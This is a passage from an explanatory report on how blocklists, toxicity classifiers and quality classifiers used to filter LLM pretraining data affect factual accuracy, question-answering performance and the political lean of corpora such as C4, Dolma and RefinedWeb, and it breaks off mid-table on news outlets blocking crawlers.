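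A test would be fairly easy because the Allen Institute for AI hosts C4 both with and without the blocklist. A researcher could take the pages that appear only in the version without the blocklist and search them for the disputed medical claims that Jia, Sontag and Agrawal found unusually well supported in C4. If the deleted pages refuted these claims more often than the remaining pages do, the blocklist would help explain that support. This is plausible for false beliefs about contraception and infection, because health workers need to use explicit terms to correct them, but much less plausible for magnet therapy.

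### Seven filters on the same samples

Blocklists, toxicity classifiers and quality classifiers all remove true text, and Stranisci and Hardmeier compared them on the same material. They drew five samples of about 103,000 English pages each from the August 2024 Common Crawl archive. They found an average of 128,000 mentions per sample of people listed in Wikidata, a public database related to Wikipedia, and counted how many each of seven filters would remove. They reported the results for four groups, divided by gender and origin. The averages below weight each group by its number of mentions.

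| Filter | Unit it acted on | Mentions removed, range across groups | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock's word list, as in C4 | Sentence | 1.6–4.2% | 2.6% |
| HateBase word list | Sentence | 0.4–0.9% | 0.5% |
| Perspective API | Sentence | 0.11–0.13% | 0.1% |
| Toxicity classifier used for the Dolma corpus | Sentence | 0.3–0.9% | 0.4% |
| Toxicity classifier used for The Pile | Sentence | 0.2–0.9% | 0.3% |
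| Quality classifier with Wikipedia as reference set | Document | 11–17% | 15% |
| Quality classifier with OpenWebText as reference set | Document | 33–45% | 42% |

The filters are only partly comparable because they worked on different units of text, as the second column shows. The word lists and toxicity classifiers removed a person's name only if the offending word or tone was in the same sentence. The quality classifiers scored whole documents, so a low score removed every name on the page. C4's actual rule also deletes whole pages, so it would have removed many more mentions than the 2.6% in the table.

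The token counts from Dodge and colleagues give a rough idea of how many more. Applied to whole pages, the C4 blocklist removed 21% of the text, between the figures for the two quality classifiers. The comparison is rough because the corpora came from different years and Google had cleaned C4 more heavily beforehand. Still, the choice of unit could explain most of the apparent gap between the Shutterstock list and the Wikipedia-based classifier.

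Even so, current pipelines probably exclude far more text for not resembling a reference set than for being offensive. The quality classifiers for Reflection's model and for DCLM each removed more than half of the text they received. The amount removed depends on where a developer sets the cut-off, whereas a blocklist that rejects any page containing a listed word has no cut-off to adjust. If true pages are equally common in what the two kinds of filter reject, quality classifiers remove many more of them, although filtering for offensive wording has attracted more of the criticism.

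Quality classifiers are also a poor substitute for a toxicity filter. The Wikipedia-based classifier kept 85% of all the sentences that mentioned people, and at least 90% of those that one of the other filters had flagged as harmful. The OpenWebText-based classifier kept 55% of all such sentences and 69% of the flagged ones. Both were therefore more likely to keep a flagged sentence than an average one. One possible reason is that quality classifiers are more likely to keep continuous prose, and news reports and stories contain violence, insults and quoted slurs, while product listings and directories do not. Text in a respectable register can still contain offensive wording, so a page that passes one kind of filter may fail the other.

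The most frequent matches show how little a word list can take into account. Among these sentences about people, the top five matches for the Shutterstock list included "sex", "porn", "nude" and "dick". "Dick" is also a common short form of Richard, so if the program ignored capital letters, some of the deleted sentences were presumably about men such as the former US vice president Dick Cheney. The top five for HateBase, a list of hate-speech terms that earlier researchers had already refined, included "slave" and "married to". Histories of slavery can't avoid the word "slave", and biographies routinely say whom their subjects were married to.

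### Blocklists since C4

Dodge and colleagues recommended against using blocklists to filter web text. Developers have mostly responded by changing what they apply the lists to. C4's blocklist also affects later corpora that reuse its text. Elazar and colleagues found that half of the distinct documents in RedPajama, a widely used open corpus from 2023, came from C4.

Some recent developers still search pages for listed words. In *From Data to Device*, Gold, Schwirjow and colleagues (2026) describe how they filtered the German web text for a German and English model from the Fraunhofer research institute. They used the German and English versions of Shutterstock's list to reduce problematic content and improve the model's behaviour. But they delete a page only if listed words make up more than 0.5% of it, so that an isolated term doesn't remove a whole document. In one Common Crawl archive,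 this step removed 0.9% of the pages that reached it. The clinic's page would be kept if it used a listed word twice in 600 words, but a 100-word forum answer would be deleted for a single use, so an isolated term can still remove a short page.

The list is dated and, according to its unofficial successor *LDNOOBW V2*, no longer maintained. V2 merges many other lists into more than 50,000 words across 75 languages. If one listed word is enough to remove a page, a longer list deletes more innocent pages. *WanJuan-CC* (2024), an English web corpus, used a list of 36,289 words intended to avoid terms that would cause excessive deletion. It then added classifiers for toxicity and pornography to catch what the list missed.

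A more common approach is to check web addresses instead of text. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) explains that rules like C4's can easily block medical and legal pages. Its developers used a list of 4.6 million banned addresses meant for universities. In a trial on 832 million pages, the list matched 0.73%. Many of the matches came from fewer than 100 harmless domains, including blogging platforms and pop culture news sites, so the developers took those domains off the list. *Olmo 3* reports removing about 1% of its pool because the addresses contained banned words or parts of words. *FLUX* describes three word lists for addresses. A word from the first list deletes a page only if it stands alone between hyphens or dots, a word from the second does so even inside a longer word, and the third list requires two matches.

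These filters keep the clinic's page whatever words it uses, unless its address contains a banned term. They also keep most offensive text. The RefinedWeb list had about 4.5 million adult links and only 390 in its category for hate and racism. *Toxicity of the Commons* (2024) says that filtering by address, as the developers of FineWeb and Llama 3 also did, may reduce pornography but doesn't directly deal with other toxic language.

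Blocking whole sites can also remove far more than the offending pages. *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024) describes blocking any site where the share of pages with banned expressions passed a low threshold. The corpus developers tried to catch as many harmful sites as possible to reduce harmful behaviour by the resulting models, and they acknowledge that their list includes many harmless sites. The blocklist could therefore remove a careful page because of what other people had written elsewhere on the same site.

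Gold and colleagues used a public address list from a French university whose categories include fake news, pornography, advertising and malware. Together, all the categories removed 1.1% of the pages that reached that step, but the paper doesn't give a separate figure for fake news. A fake news category can remove politely written falsehoods that a word list would miss. But it also removes accurate pages on listed sites and misses false pages on other sites.

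## Toxicity scores, unreliable news and what filtered models can answer

A toxicity classifier scores a whole passage instead of searching for single words, but developers train it to predict how rude the passage seems to readers, regardless of whether it is true. Rude text may still be more likely to be false. In 2020, researchers found that less reliable news outlets tended to have a larger share of toxic pages in a replica of GPT-2's training corpus, so removing toxic pages could raise the share of true ones. In 2023, another group found that most of the models it trained on text filtered for toxicity answered questions slightly worse than a model trained on unfiltered text.

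### How Perspective API learned to score comments

Both groups used Perspective API, which Jigsaw launched in 2017 to help publishers moderate reader comments. More than 1,000 partners have used it, almost two billion times a day, according to Jigsaw's *Supporting Online Conversations at Scale with AI*. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and would probably drive someone out of the conversation. The service also scores comments separately for insults, profanity, threats, identity attacks and sexually explicit text.

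Jigsaw trained the classifier on comments that people had rated. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) reports that the version available in 2020 learned from comments on Wikipedia, the New York Times and other news sites. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes a later version, for which Jigsaw used 38 million records from the service's own traffic. That model reads individual characters instead of whole words, which helps it recognise swearing disguised with odd spelling.

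Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues (2022) describe the rating task in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*. Raters mark a comment as very toxic, toxic, not toxic or unsure, using roughly the definition above, then answer separate questions about insults, profanity, threats and identity attacks. None of the definitions mentions accuracy, so a rater who follows them should mark a polite claim that vaccines contain microchips as not toxic, and a reply that correctly denies it but calls the other person a moron as toxic.

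The word "unreasonable" lets truth affect the label to some extent, since a rater might apply it to a wild conspiracy theory. The definition also requires that the comment be likely to drive people away, but Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bye Bye Perspective API* that under the rating instructions either condition is enough for the label. Some false comments may therefore have counted as toxic because they were absurd. Raters also differ in what they find toxic. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), participants disagreed in some way about 85% of the comments they rated.

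### What a score of 0.5 means

A toxicity score is supposed to predict how readers will react to a text. In an example from VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI*, seven out of ten raters call a comment toxic, so a classifier might predict a 70% likelihood that someone will find it toxic. On this reading, a score of 0.5 means that about half of readers would find the text toxic. Gehman and colleagues interpret scores as probabilities and count a document as toxic if it scores 0.5 or higher.

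Hartmann and colleagues object that Jigsaw normalised the scores against a set of texts of which half were toxic. Toxic text is much rarer on the web, so the same score should mean less there. Suppose the score *s* is the correct probability for the balanced set, and the toxic share of a corpus is *t*. If toxic and harmless texts otherwise resemble those in the balanced set, Bayes' theorem gives:

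**chance that a page is toxic = *t* × *s* ÷ (*t* × *s* + (1 − *t*) × (1 − *s*))**

In a corpus where 3% of pages are toxic, a page that scores 0.5 then has a 3% chance of being toxic, and one that scores 0.9 has a 22% chance. A filter with a cut-off of 0.5 would remove many harmless pages. The classifier did better in a small check by Gehman and colleagues. Three of them judged 100 documents from their corpus and agreed with the classifier's scores 88% of the time.

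A cut-off of 0.5 could also filter out different text from one year to the next, because Jigsaw retrained the model without announcing every change. Hartmann and colleagues cite a rescoring of *RealToxicityPrompts* with a later version, which moved about 10,000 prompts from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 the other way, nearly halving the number of toxic prompts. They also cite a finding that the service scored only the first 501 characters of each text, so a developer who submitted whole pages would have missed any insults after that point.

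Some known errors affect true statements directly. In Jigsaw's early tests, "I am a gay man" scored as toxic because it named an identity. Toxicity classifiers also tend to flag counterspeech (replies that oppose hateful statements) and to miss hateful statements that use no offensive words. A filter could therefore remove a page that quotes a hateful falsehood to refute it, and keep a page that politely asserts the same falsehood.

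### The closure of Perspective API

Jigsaw will shut the service down on 31 December 2026. The company explains in its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* that demand for a standalone tool has fallen, and that it won't help users move to another one.

Several classifiers could take its place, but none has become the standard. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on data that Jigsaw released for public competitions, so it follows much the same definition of toxicity. According to its documentation, it scores swearing as toxic whatever the author's tone or intent. OpenAI offers a free moderation service with thirteen fixed categories. Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma are language models that classify text against a policy the user writes.

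A developer could include accuracy in such a policy, but the model would then have to judge claims from memory. Like the model that graded pages for the Gaperon filter, it would have difficulty with claims it can't check. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets to keep the old scores available for comparison.

### Toxic pages and unreliable outlets

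The best evidence that toxicity filtering can favour truth comes from Gehman and colleagues. They scored two corpora of about 8 million Reddit-linked pages each for toxicity: GPT-2's training corpus and OpenWebText, its open replica. Scores were 0.5 or higher for 2.1% of pages in OpenWebText and 4.3% in GPT-2's corpus, even though OpenAI had excluded links from a list of offensive Reddit communities.

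The researchers then matched pages in the replica to the news outlet ratings that Baly and colleagues compiled in 2018. Outlets with lower ratings for factual reporting tended to have a larger share of toxic pages, with a Spearman correlation of −0.35. The replica also contains at least 212,000 pages that people had shared in Reddit communities that were later banned or restricted, and these pages contained much more toxicity than the rest.

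About 2.3 million pages appear in both corpora, and at least 272,000 of them come from outlets of low or mixed reliability. That is 12% of all the shared pages. The paper describes it as 12% of the shared pages that have a reliability rating, but the unreliable share of those must be higher because there are fewer of them.

A Spearman correlation compares two rankings, in this case of outlets by reliability and by toxic share. A value of −1 would mean the rankings were exact opposites, and 0 would mean no tendency either way. Squaring −0.35 gives 0.12, so one ranking accounts for about 12% of the variation in the other. In a random pair of outlets that differ in reliability, the less reliable one would have the larger toxic share roughly six or seven times in ten.

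The correlation doesn't show how much the share of toxic pages differs between unreliable and reliable outlets. It could be the same if toxic pages made up 3% of a typical unreliable outlet and 2% of a typical reliable one, or 30% and 2%. Because it compares outlets, it also can't show that an outlet's rude articles are false more often than its polite ones.

Rudeness and unreliability could plausibly be linked within outlets too. An editor who checks facts will probably also cut insults, and a writer trying to enrage readers has less reason to be careful. But reliable outlets also report on racism, sexual violence and war, and quote what people said. If the classifier gives such reports high scores, the link between actual rudeness and unreliability could be stronger than −0.35, but a filter based on the classifier would still remove the reports.

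Toxicity still looks like a better sign of unreliability than GPT-3's quality score, which did not differ detectably between reliable and unreliable outlets rated on the same list. The two studies used different statistics, so the size of the advantage is unknown.

### How much a filter could gain

Suppose a corpus has 100,000 pages, of which 12,000 come from unreliable outlets. The table shows three invented filters. The first two remove 2.1% of all pages, which matches the toxic share in OpenWebText. The third removes 24%.

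| Filter | Other pages removed | Pages from unreliable outlets removed | Share of unreliable outlets' pages kept | Unreliable outlets' share of the corpus afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild, with toxic pages more common at unreliable outlets | 1,320 | 780 | 93.5% | 11.5% |
| Mild, with all toxic pages at unreliable outlets | 0 | 2,100 | 82.5% | 10.1% |
| Strict, with toxic pages more common at unreliable outlets | 18,480 | 5,520 | 54% | 8.5% |

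The second row shows the most that a filter removing so few pages could achieve. Even if every page it removed came from an unreliable outlet, more than four fifths of those outlets' pages would remain, because their toxicity scores are low enough to pass. The strict filter removes more of these pages, but for each one it also removes more than three pages from other sources.

The ratio of the two keep rates is about 1.05 in the first row, 1.21 in the second and 1.46 in the third. As with other outlet figures, the ratios for true and false pages would probably be closer to one.

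The 24% figure comes from Longpre and colleagues, who also used a Perspective cut-off of 0.5 but applied it to C4. The filter may have removed so much more than 2.1% partly because their version of C4 had not gone through the word blocklist and so still contained pornography. Toxic pages in C4 were also about two and a half times as long as the average page, which would raise the figure if it counts text instead of pages. The classifier had probably changed as well. A published cut-off alone therefore gives little idea of how much a toxicity filter removes.

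### Question answering after filtering

To test the effect of filtering on models directly, Longpre and colleagues trained models of 1.5 billion parameters on versions of C4 filtered at several cut-offs for toxicity or quality. They measured quality with the classifier from Google's GLaM and PaLM models. They then fine-tuned the models (trained them further on examples of a task) and tested them on about 30 question-answering datasets.

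The table gives the average change in question-answering performance, relative to a model trained on the full dataset.

| Filter | Share of data kept | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, cut-off 0.95 | 98% | +0.2 |
| Toxicity, cut-off 0.9 | 95% | −0.7 |
| Toxicity, cut-off 0.7 | 86% | −1.2 |
| Toxicity, cut-off 0.5 | 76% | −2.0 |
| Toxicity, cut-off 0.3 | 61% | −2.7 |
| Least toxic pages removed | 92% | +1.7 |
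| Quality, mildest cut-off | 91% | +2.5 |
| Quality, third-mildest cut-off | 73% | +1.2 |
| Quality, strictest cut-off | 46% | +0.7 |
| Highest-quality pages removed | 73% | −3.1 |

The mildest quality filter improved performance in six of seven question categories, by between 0.7 for questions about web text and 6.4 for academic questions. Performance fell only on questions about books. The toxicity filter with a cut-off of 0.5 lowered performance in all seven categories, most on questions based on Wikipedia (−4.2) and biomedical questions (−3.3).

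Results for single categories vary erratically between cut-offs. On Wikipedia questions, for example, the quality filters gave changes of +1.2, −1.2, −0.3 and −1.2 as they became stricter, so differences of a point or two may be noise. The averages for toxicity are more convincing because they fall steadily across five cut-offs.

Longpre and colleagues caution that the losses may simply reflect the smaller amount of training data. Their other results suggest that the amount isn't the whole explanation. A quality filter that kept 73% of the data improved the average, while a toxicity filter that kept slightly more lowered it. Removing the least toxic 8% of the data also improved the average. On The Pile, removing the academic sources (13% of the data) hardly changed the average, whereas removing the books (7%) lowered it by 2.7 points. So what a filter removes seems to matter at least as much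 as how much it removes. The study didn't train a model on C4 with a random quarter of the pages removed, which would have shown how much of the toxicity loss came from volume.

### Why toxic pages can score well on quality

Longpre and colleagues also compared the two scores on the same documents and found that pages with high toxicity scores had higher quality scores on average than pages with low toxicity scores. They suggest that books partly explain this. The books in The Pile contained by far the most profane and sexual text of any source in the dataset, but their predicted quality was high.

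This is less surprising given that the quality classifier's reference set included books. The classifier learned to favour text that resembles them, and novels contain quarrels, sex and swearing. The pattern also fits Stranisci and Hardmeier's finding that quality classifiers tend to keep sentences flagged as harmful.

Removing such prose could account for some of the losses in question answering. A long, bitter argument about a court case contains names, dates, reasons and replies that a page of shoe sizes lacks. But informative text isn't always true. A novel may help a model follow who did what to whom without teaching it any facts.

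### Reading, knowledge and the missing questions

The question-answering results don't measure truth, because many of the datasets test reading comprehension by supplying a passage that contains the answer. A model pretrained on more varied prose may do better on them without having learned more facts. Fine-tuning can also teach a model facts or habits that its pretraining text lacked. Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned every model in the same way, so the differences between models come from pretraining, but they could be differences in language skill, knowledge or both.

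None of the datasets targeted true claims that usually appear in offensive text. A test of such claims might ask what a street name for a drug refers to, what a politician shouted in a recorded outburst, or which sexual practices transmit a particular infection. The model would have to answer from memory, without a passage to read. The test would also need similarly difficult control questions whose answers appear mainly in polite text, to distinguish a loss of these facts from a general loss of ability.

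The closest evidence comes from tests of whether models can recognise toxic text. The models trained on the most heavily filtered text produced the least toxic text but were also the worst at recognising it. The model trained without the least toxic pages did best on every dataset for this task. Knowing that a phrase is a slur is a kind of knowledge, and the filter removed it here. This doesn't show that facts about medicine or law disappear as easily, because most of those also appear on polite pages.

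When a filter removes nearly everything on a subject, a model can lose the ability to answer exam questions about it. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, deliberately removed medical content from FineWeb-Edu and trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters on the rest. The largest model performed at about chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in other subjects.

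When the filter removed individual medical words and passages wherever they occurred, a developer would have needed, by one measure, about 7,000 times as much computing power to reach the same skill with medical text. When it removed whole medical documents, the factor was about 30, presumably because medical facts remained in documents about other things. A toxicity filter leaves far more of most subjects in place, so its effect on knowledge should generally be small, and greatest for subjects with little polite text about them.

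### Training without filters

All these models were small by current standards, and the case for filtering may weaken as models grow. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) trained models on random samples of Common Crawl, either unfiltered or passed through one of five filters. The first filter removed text that wasn't English, the second removed highly repetitive text, and the third removed text that lacked common English words. The fourth combined these with similar rules, and the fifth added deduplication and DCLM's quality classifier, leaving 2.1% of the text.

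The researchers trained each model for many passes over its data and compared the best results, regardless of how much compute they took. At 15 million parameters, models trained on filtered text did better, but at 330 million and above, models trained on the raw sample eventually overtook all the others. The researchers also added documents whose words they had shuffled, and most of these additions improved the 330-million-parameter model once it had trained long enough.

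With larger samples, it took more computing power for unfiltered text to outperform filtered text. For a model with a billion parameters, unfiltered text overtook the fourth filter after about one pass over a sample of 670 million tokens, but only after about ten passes over a sample of 10 billion. Extrapolating to the full 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues estimate that training without a filter would become the better choice at around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, about 2,000 times the largest training run they cite. They still expect filtering to help at the computing budgets developers have now.

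None of the five filters used a toxicity classifier. But if large models can learn from shuffled words, they can presumably also learn from toxic pages, which are usually intelligible prose. Longpre and colleagues had already found that toxicity filtering hurt performance at 1.5 billion parameters, a scale at which quality filtering still helped. Toxic text seems unlikely to become less useful to larger models, but apparently nobody has tested this at scale.

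The experiment measured how well models predicted text from C4, FineWeb-Edu and a collection of synthetic articles, all of which can contain errors. Mohri and colleagues treat false text as a separate danger, because a model will learn that the capital of France is Copenhagen if its training data repeats the claim often enough. To estimate how common false text is, they searched Common Crawl for pages related to exam questions and had a model judge whether each page supported or contradicted the correct answer.

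| Subject | Average number of supporting pages per question | Average number of contradicting pages per question |
|---|---|---|
| World religions | 5.89 | 0.00 |
| Astronomy | 2.03 | 0.14 |
| College biology | 2.67 | 0.17 |
| Medical genetics | 2.80 | 0.23 |

For these subjects, raw web text supports the right answer at least twelve times as often as it contradicts it. But few people have a reason to lie online about chromosomes or the orbit of Mars. Web text was much less accurate on the disputed medical claims that Jia, Sontag and Agrawal examined. Of the pages in Dolma that took a side on magnet therapy, 66% supported it.

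Mohri and colleagues also derive a condition for when a filter makes a model's answer more accurate. In their simplified model, the probability of the right answer is the share *P* of relevant training pages that give it, with the most relevant pages counting most. After filtering, this becomes:

***P* after filtering = *P* ÷ (*P* + (1 − *P*) × keep rate of wrong pages ÷ keep rate of right pages)**

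This is the keep-rate test applied to a single question. For astronomy, *P* calculated from the table is about 93.5%. A filter that keeps right pages 1.05 times as often as wrong ones, which is the outlet ratio for the first invented filter, would raise *P* to 93.8%. For magnet therapy in Dolma, the same filter would raise *P* from 34% to 35%. Even that small gain assumes that the wrong pages are ruder than the right ones, which is unlikely for commercial health sites.

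The formula also covers the opposite case, such as a false belief about infection that health workers correct in explicit language. If a toxicity filter removed a larger share of the correct pages than of the incorrect ones, the model's answers about that belief would get worse, even if the share of true content in the whole corpus rose.

### Why developers still filter for toxicity

Developers filter for toxicity mainly to influence how a model behaves. Rathi and Radford write that most leading AI companies use basic data filtering as part of their safety work, citing reports from OpenAI, Google and Meta. That work covers dangerous knowledge as well as offensive language. The Fraunhofer researchers gave a similar reason for using a word list on German text.

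There is good evidence that filtering out toxic text makes a model's output less toxic. Gehman and colleagues trained GPT-2 further on documents with low toxicity scores and then had it write without a prompt. The chance of at least one toxic passage in 25 attempts fell from 33% to 9%. Further training on toxic documents raised it to 93%. A company whose chatbot talks to children could reasonably accept a two-point loss in question answering in exchange for the drop from 33% to 9%.

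Two later lines of work question whether removing whole pages is the best way to make a model less toxic. Mohri and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment with text from the forum 4chan, which suggested that toxic behaviour is easier to remove after pretraining if the model has seen toxic text. The method that Rathi and Radford used for medicine suggests excluding individual words or passages from training and keeping the rest of the page. Applied to toxicity, it could remove the word "moron" from a patient's forum post and leave the description of a side effect, though they did not test it on toxic text.

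## Political content before and after curation in Olmo 3 and other corpora

If filters favour mainstream sources, they may also tilt a corpus toward the politics of those sources. The most direct evidence comes from researchers who counted left-leaning and right-leaning documents in the training data of several open models and found more left-leaning ones in every corpus. In Olmo 3, however, the more heavily curated of two pretraining sets leaned slightly less left. The researchers had no unfiltered web text for comparison, so they couldn't determine the effect of any filter.

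### Political lean and truth

The suspicion that quality filters are politically biased starts from reference sets such as GPT-3's, which included a lot of news that Reddit users had linked to. Gururangan and colleagues cite a 2016 survey in which 43% of Reddit users identified as liberal and 19% as conservative. A classifier trained on Reddit users' links might learn to prefer the vocabulary of the outlets those users read. It would then be selecting for acceptability, because which political claims seem conventional depends partly on which outlets people treat as authoritative.

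A political lean is neither true nor false. "The state should pay for childcare" expresses a preference, which can't be fact-checked. Two accurate articles about the same rise in the minimum wage can lean in opposite directions if one reports the higher pay and the other the lost jobs. A tilt reduces the truth in a corpus only if it removes facts that mainly one side reports or if the favoured side makes more false claims, and counting left-leaning and right-leaning documents doesn't show whether either is the case.

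Selecting for truth could also change a corpus's politics. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024) studied reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training. Those trained on truthfulness data gave higher scores to left-leaning statements, and differences in style between true and false examples did not seem to explain most of this. A shift to the left after filtering would therefore not show that the filter had failed to select for truth.

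### How the researchers labelled documents

*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) first covered OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, and added Olmo 3 in a September 2026 revision. The researchers drew uniform random samples from each corpus, usually about 200,000 documents, and left out collections of code. In an early check, samples of 100,000 and 200,000 documents from the same corpus had nearly identical shares of political documents.

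For the revision, two language models, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, labelled each document left, right or neutral. Their instructions were to consider partisan vocabulary, policy positions and the choice of what to cover. If one model chose a side and the other chose neutral, the final label was that side. If they chose opposite sides, the final label was Gemma's. The instructions give "estate tax" as an example of left-leaning vocabulary and "death tax" as its right-leaning counterpart. But "estate tax" is the tax's legal name in the United States, so a dry page of tax advice could look slightly left-leaning for using the standard term.

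The researchers checked the labels against 2,923 news articles that people had rated for political slant. Each model's labels matched the human labels about 70% of the time. Both models correctly identified only half of the left-leaning articles, compared with roughly 70% of the right-leaning ones, which would make a corpus look less left-leaning than it is.

Errors on neutral documents could have the opposite effect. Qwen labelled about 10% of the neutral news articles as left- or right-leaning. The rate must be much lower for recipes and product pages, but neutral documents make up well over 90% of the pretraining corpora, so even rare errors could account for many of the documents labelled political. An earlier version of the study used Llama 3.1, which labelled 14.1% of neutral articles as left-leaning and 5.5% as right-leaning. Errors in that proportion would make a corpus with no political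 content appear to lean left by 2.6 to 1.

### The left-to-right ratios

The table gives the number of left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one. The OLMo 2 ratios follow from the study's document counts.

| Data | Use | Left-to-right ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Main pretraining of Olmo 3 | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Final part of Olmo 3's pretraining | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Pretraining of Falcon 2 | 2.27 |
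| The Pile | Pretraining of Pythia | 2.55 |
| Two post-training sets | Teaching Olmo 3 to answer users | 6.28 and 4.46 |
| Dolma, older version | Main pretraining of OLMo 2 | 2.75 |
| Dolmino, older version | Final part of OLMo 2's pretraining | 3.12 |

The Allen Institute for AI curates its Dolmino sets more heavily than its Dolma sets. The Dolmino set has a higher ratio than its Dolma counterpart for OLMo 2 but not for Olmo 3, which suggests that curation does not consistently favour the left.

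Neither comparison isolates the effect of a filter, because the sets contain different kinds of material. If Dolmino 3 were a filtered copy of Dolma 3, the keep rate of left-leaning pages would be 0.94 times that of right-leaning ones. The same calculation for the two OLMo 2 sets gives 1.13 times. But pages from 94 popular US news outlets make up about 1.3% of Dolma 3 and 0.12% of the more curated Dolmino 3. Dolmino 3's lower ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning pages may reflect this smaller share of news.

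Comparisons with the other corpora are even weaker. The ratios for RefinedWeb and The Pile match the counts in the earlier version almost exactly, even though the revision describes different labelling models. If the researchers carried over the old labels, part of the gap between these corpora and Dolma 3 comes from the change in labelling models.

The largest jump occurs in post-training, after web filtering. Some of the most common topics in the post-training data have keywords such as "stereotypes", "inclusive", "harmful" and "respectful", which suggests that the data includes example answers for teaching a chatbot to handle offensive requests. A labeller could easily read such answers as left-leaning. The jump involves few documents, since only 1.6% of OLMo 2's first post-training set had a political label, compared with about 6% of its main pretraining corpus.

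### Which outlets supply each side

Ceron and colleagues also checked the political lean by counting pages from the 94 news outlets, a method that doesn't rely on labels for individual documents. Left-leaning outlets supplied 85.9% of these pages in RefinedWeb, 84.6% in Dolma 3 and 79.9% in Dolmino 3. These shares are high partly because 74 of the 94 outlets, or 79%, count as left-leaning. In an earlier version of the paper, the researchers corrected for this by giving more weight to pages from right-leaning outlets. Applying the same correction to the new figures gives left-leaning shares of about 62%, 60% and 52%, so Dolmino 3 is close to balanced on this measure.

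An outlet counts as left-leaning if more of its rated articles lean left than right, no matter how many are neutral. Most of the rated articles were neutral, so much of the text from these outlets may have no clear lean.

For OLMo 2, the researchers traced political documents to their websites and found that left-leaning and right-leaning text differed clearly in register. The Guardian and HuffPost were the main sources of left-leaning text. Right-leaning text came more often from blogs and online communities such as FreeRepublic, with smaller contributions from established publications such as National Review and The Telegraph. The next table gives the share of each side's documents that came from blogs and from prominent news outlets among the 25 most common sources.

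| Source | Less curated set | More curated set |
|---|---|---|
| Blogs, share of left-leaning documents | 12% | 7% |
| Blogs, share of right-leaning documents | 17% | 21% |
| News outlets, share of left-leaning documents | 11% | 14% |
| News outlets, share of right-leaning documents | 7% | 1% |

A preference for journalistic prose could explain the changes in left-leaning content, but not why right-leaning news nearly disappeared. In the more curated set, the notable right-leaning sources included Conservapedia and the Institute for Creation Research, while the left-leaning ones included Wikipedia. The institute's inclusion matters for truth because its claim that the Earth is young is a factual error, not a political preference. Its articles are written like science articles and Conservapedia's like encyclopedia entries, so a filter that scores register could rate both highly. The study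 did not test this explanation.

Left-leaning and right-leaning documents mostly cover the same topics. They shared 16 of their 20 most common topics in Dolma 3 and 14 in Dolmino 3. In both sets, gender and LGBTQ rights appeared only in the left-leaning top 20, and Christianity and markets only in the right-leaning top 20. The two sides often emphasized different aspects of the topics they shared. On climate, for example, left-leaning documents stressed urgency and scientific authority, while right-leaning ones stressed economic stability and doubts about rapid regulation.

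### Stances on eight policy issues

A single left-to-right ratio can hide changes that cancel out. Ceron and colleagues therefore also had a language model judge whether each political document supported or opposed eight policies. They summarised the result as:

**stance = (supporting − opposing) ÷ (supporting + opposing)**

A stance of 1 means that every document that takes a position supports the policy, and −1 means that all of them oppose it. The following values come from the published counts for OLMo 2's two pretraining sets.

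| Policy | Less curated set | More curated set | Direction of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| More environmental protection | 0.60 | 0.65 | Left |
| Open foreign policy | 0.23 | 0.31 | Left |
| Law and order | −0.15 | −0.37 | Left |
| Restrictive migration policy | −0.17 | −0.27 | Left |
| Larger welfare state | 0.53 | 0.31 | Right |
| Liberal society | 0.58 | 0.52 | Right |
| Free-market economic policy | −0.52 | −0.41 | Right |
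| Restrictive public spending | −0.56 | −0.40 | Right |

The more curated set is further left on four issues and further right on the other four, which include all three that concern economics or welfare. A filter that simply selected for the politics of left-leaning newspapers would probably not produce this pattern, but a difference in subject matter between the two sets could.

The stance labels also contain errors. The earlier version labelled the pretraining corpora as opposing an open foreign policy on balance, but newer labelling models label them as supporting it.

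### The correlation between data and models

Ceron and colleagues tested whether models' stances match those in their training data by asking the models to agree or disagree with 239 statements from voting advice websites in seven European countries. They varied the wording and instructions and collected 2,160 answers per statement. Across the eight policies, those with more support in the data tended to get more support in the models' answers, with a correlation of 0.88 between the two sets of stances.

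The result fits the idea that models absorb political positions from their data. *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023), which presented an early version of this idea, found that BERT-family models were more socially conservative than GPT models and suggested that the older books in BERT's training data might be the reason.

A correlation across eight issues can't establish that cause. For a single dataset and model, the 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.88 runs from about 0.46 to 0.98. Correlation also doesn't measure differences in overall level, so a model could be well to the left of its data on every issue and still correlate strongly with it.

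A bigger problem is that the pretraining corpora resemble one another. Their stances correlate at 0.96 on average. If a model's stances correlate at 0.88 with one corpus, and that corpus correlates at 0.96 with another, the model must correlate with the second at 0.71 or more, even if it never trained on it:

**0.88 × 0.96 − √((1 − 0.88²) × (1 − 0.96²)) ≈ 0.71**

The figure therefore can't show which corpus shaped a model, let alone which filter. The OLMo 2 model favoured mostly the same policies before post-training as afterwards, although its answers were less consistent beforehand. This is somewhat better evidence that pretraining plays a role. To establish the cause, researchers would need to train otherwise identical models on corpora that differ only in their political mix.

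### Outlets that block crawlers

A corpus's political content can also change before any filter runs, because many publishers now instruct AI companies' crawlers not to collect their pages. In *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) checked the instructions that 3,668 rated news outlets give OpenAI's crawler.

| Outlets | Share blocking OpenAI's crawler |
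|---|---|
| Politically neutral | 58.0% |
| Left-leaning | 19.6% |
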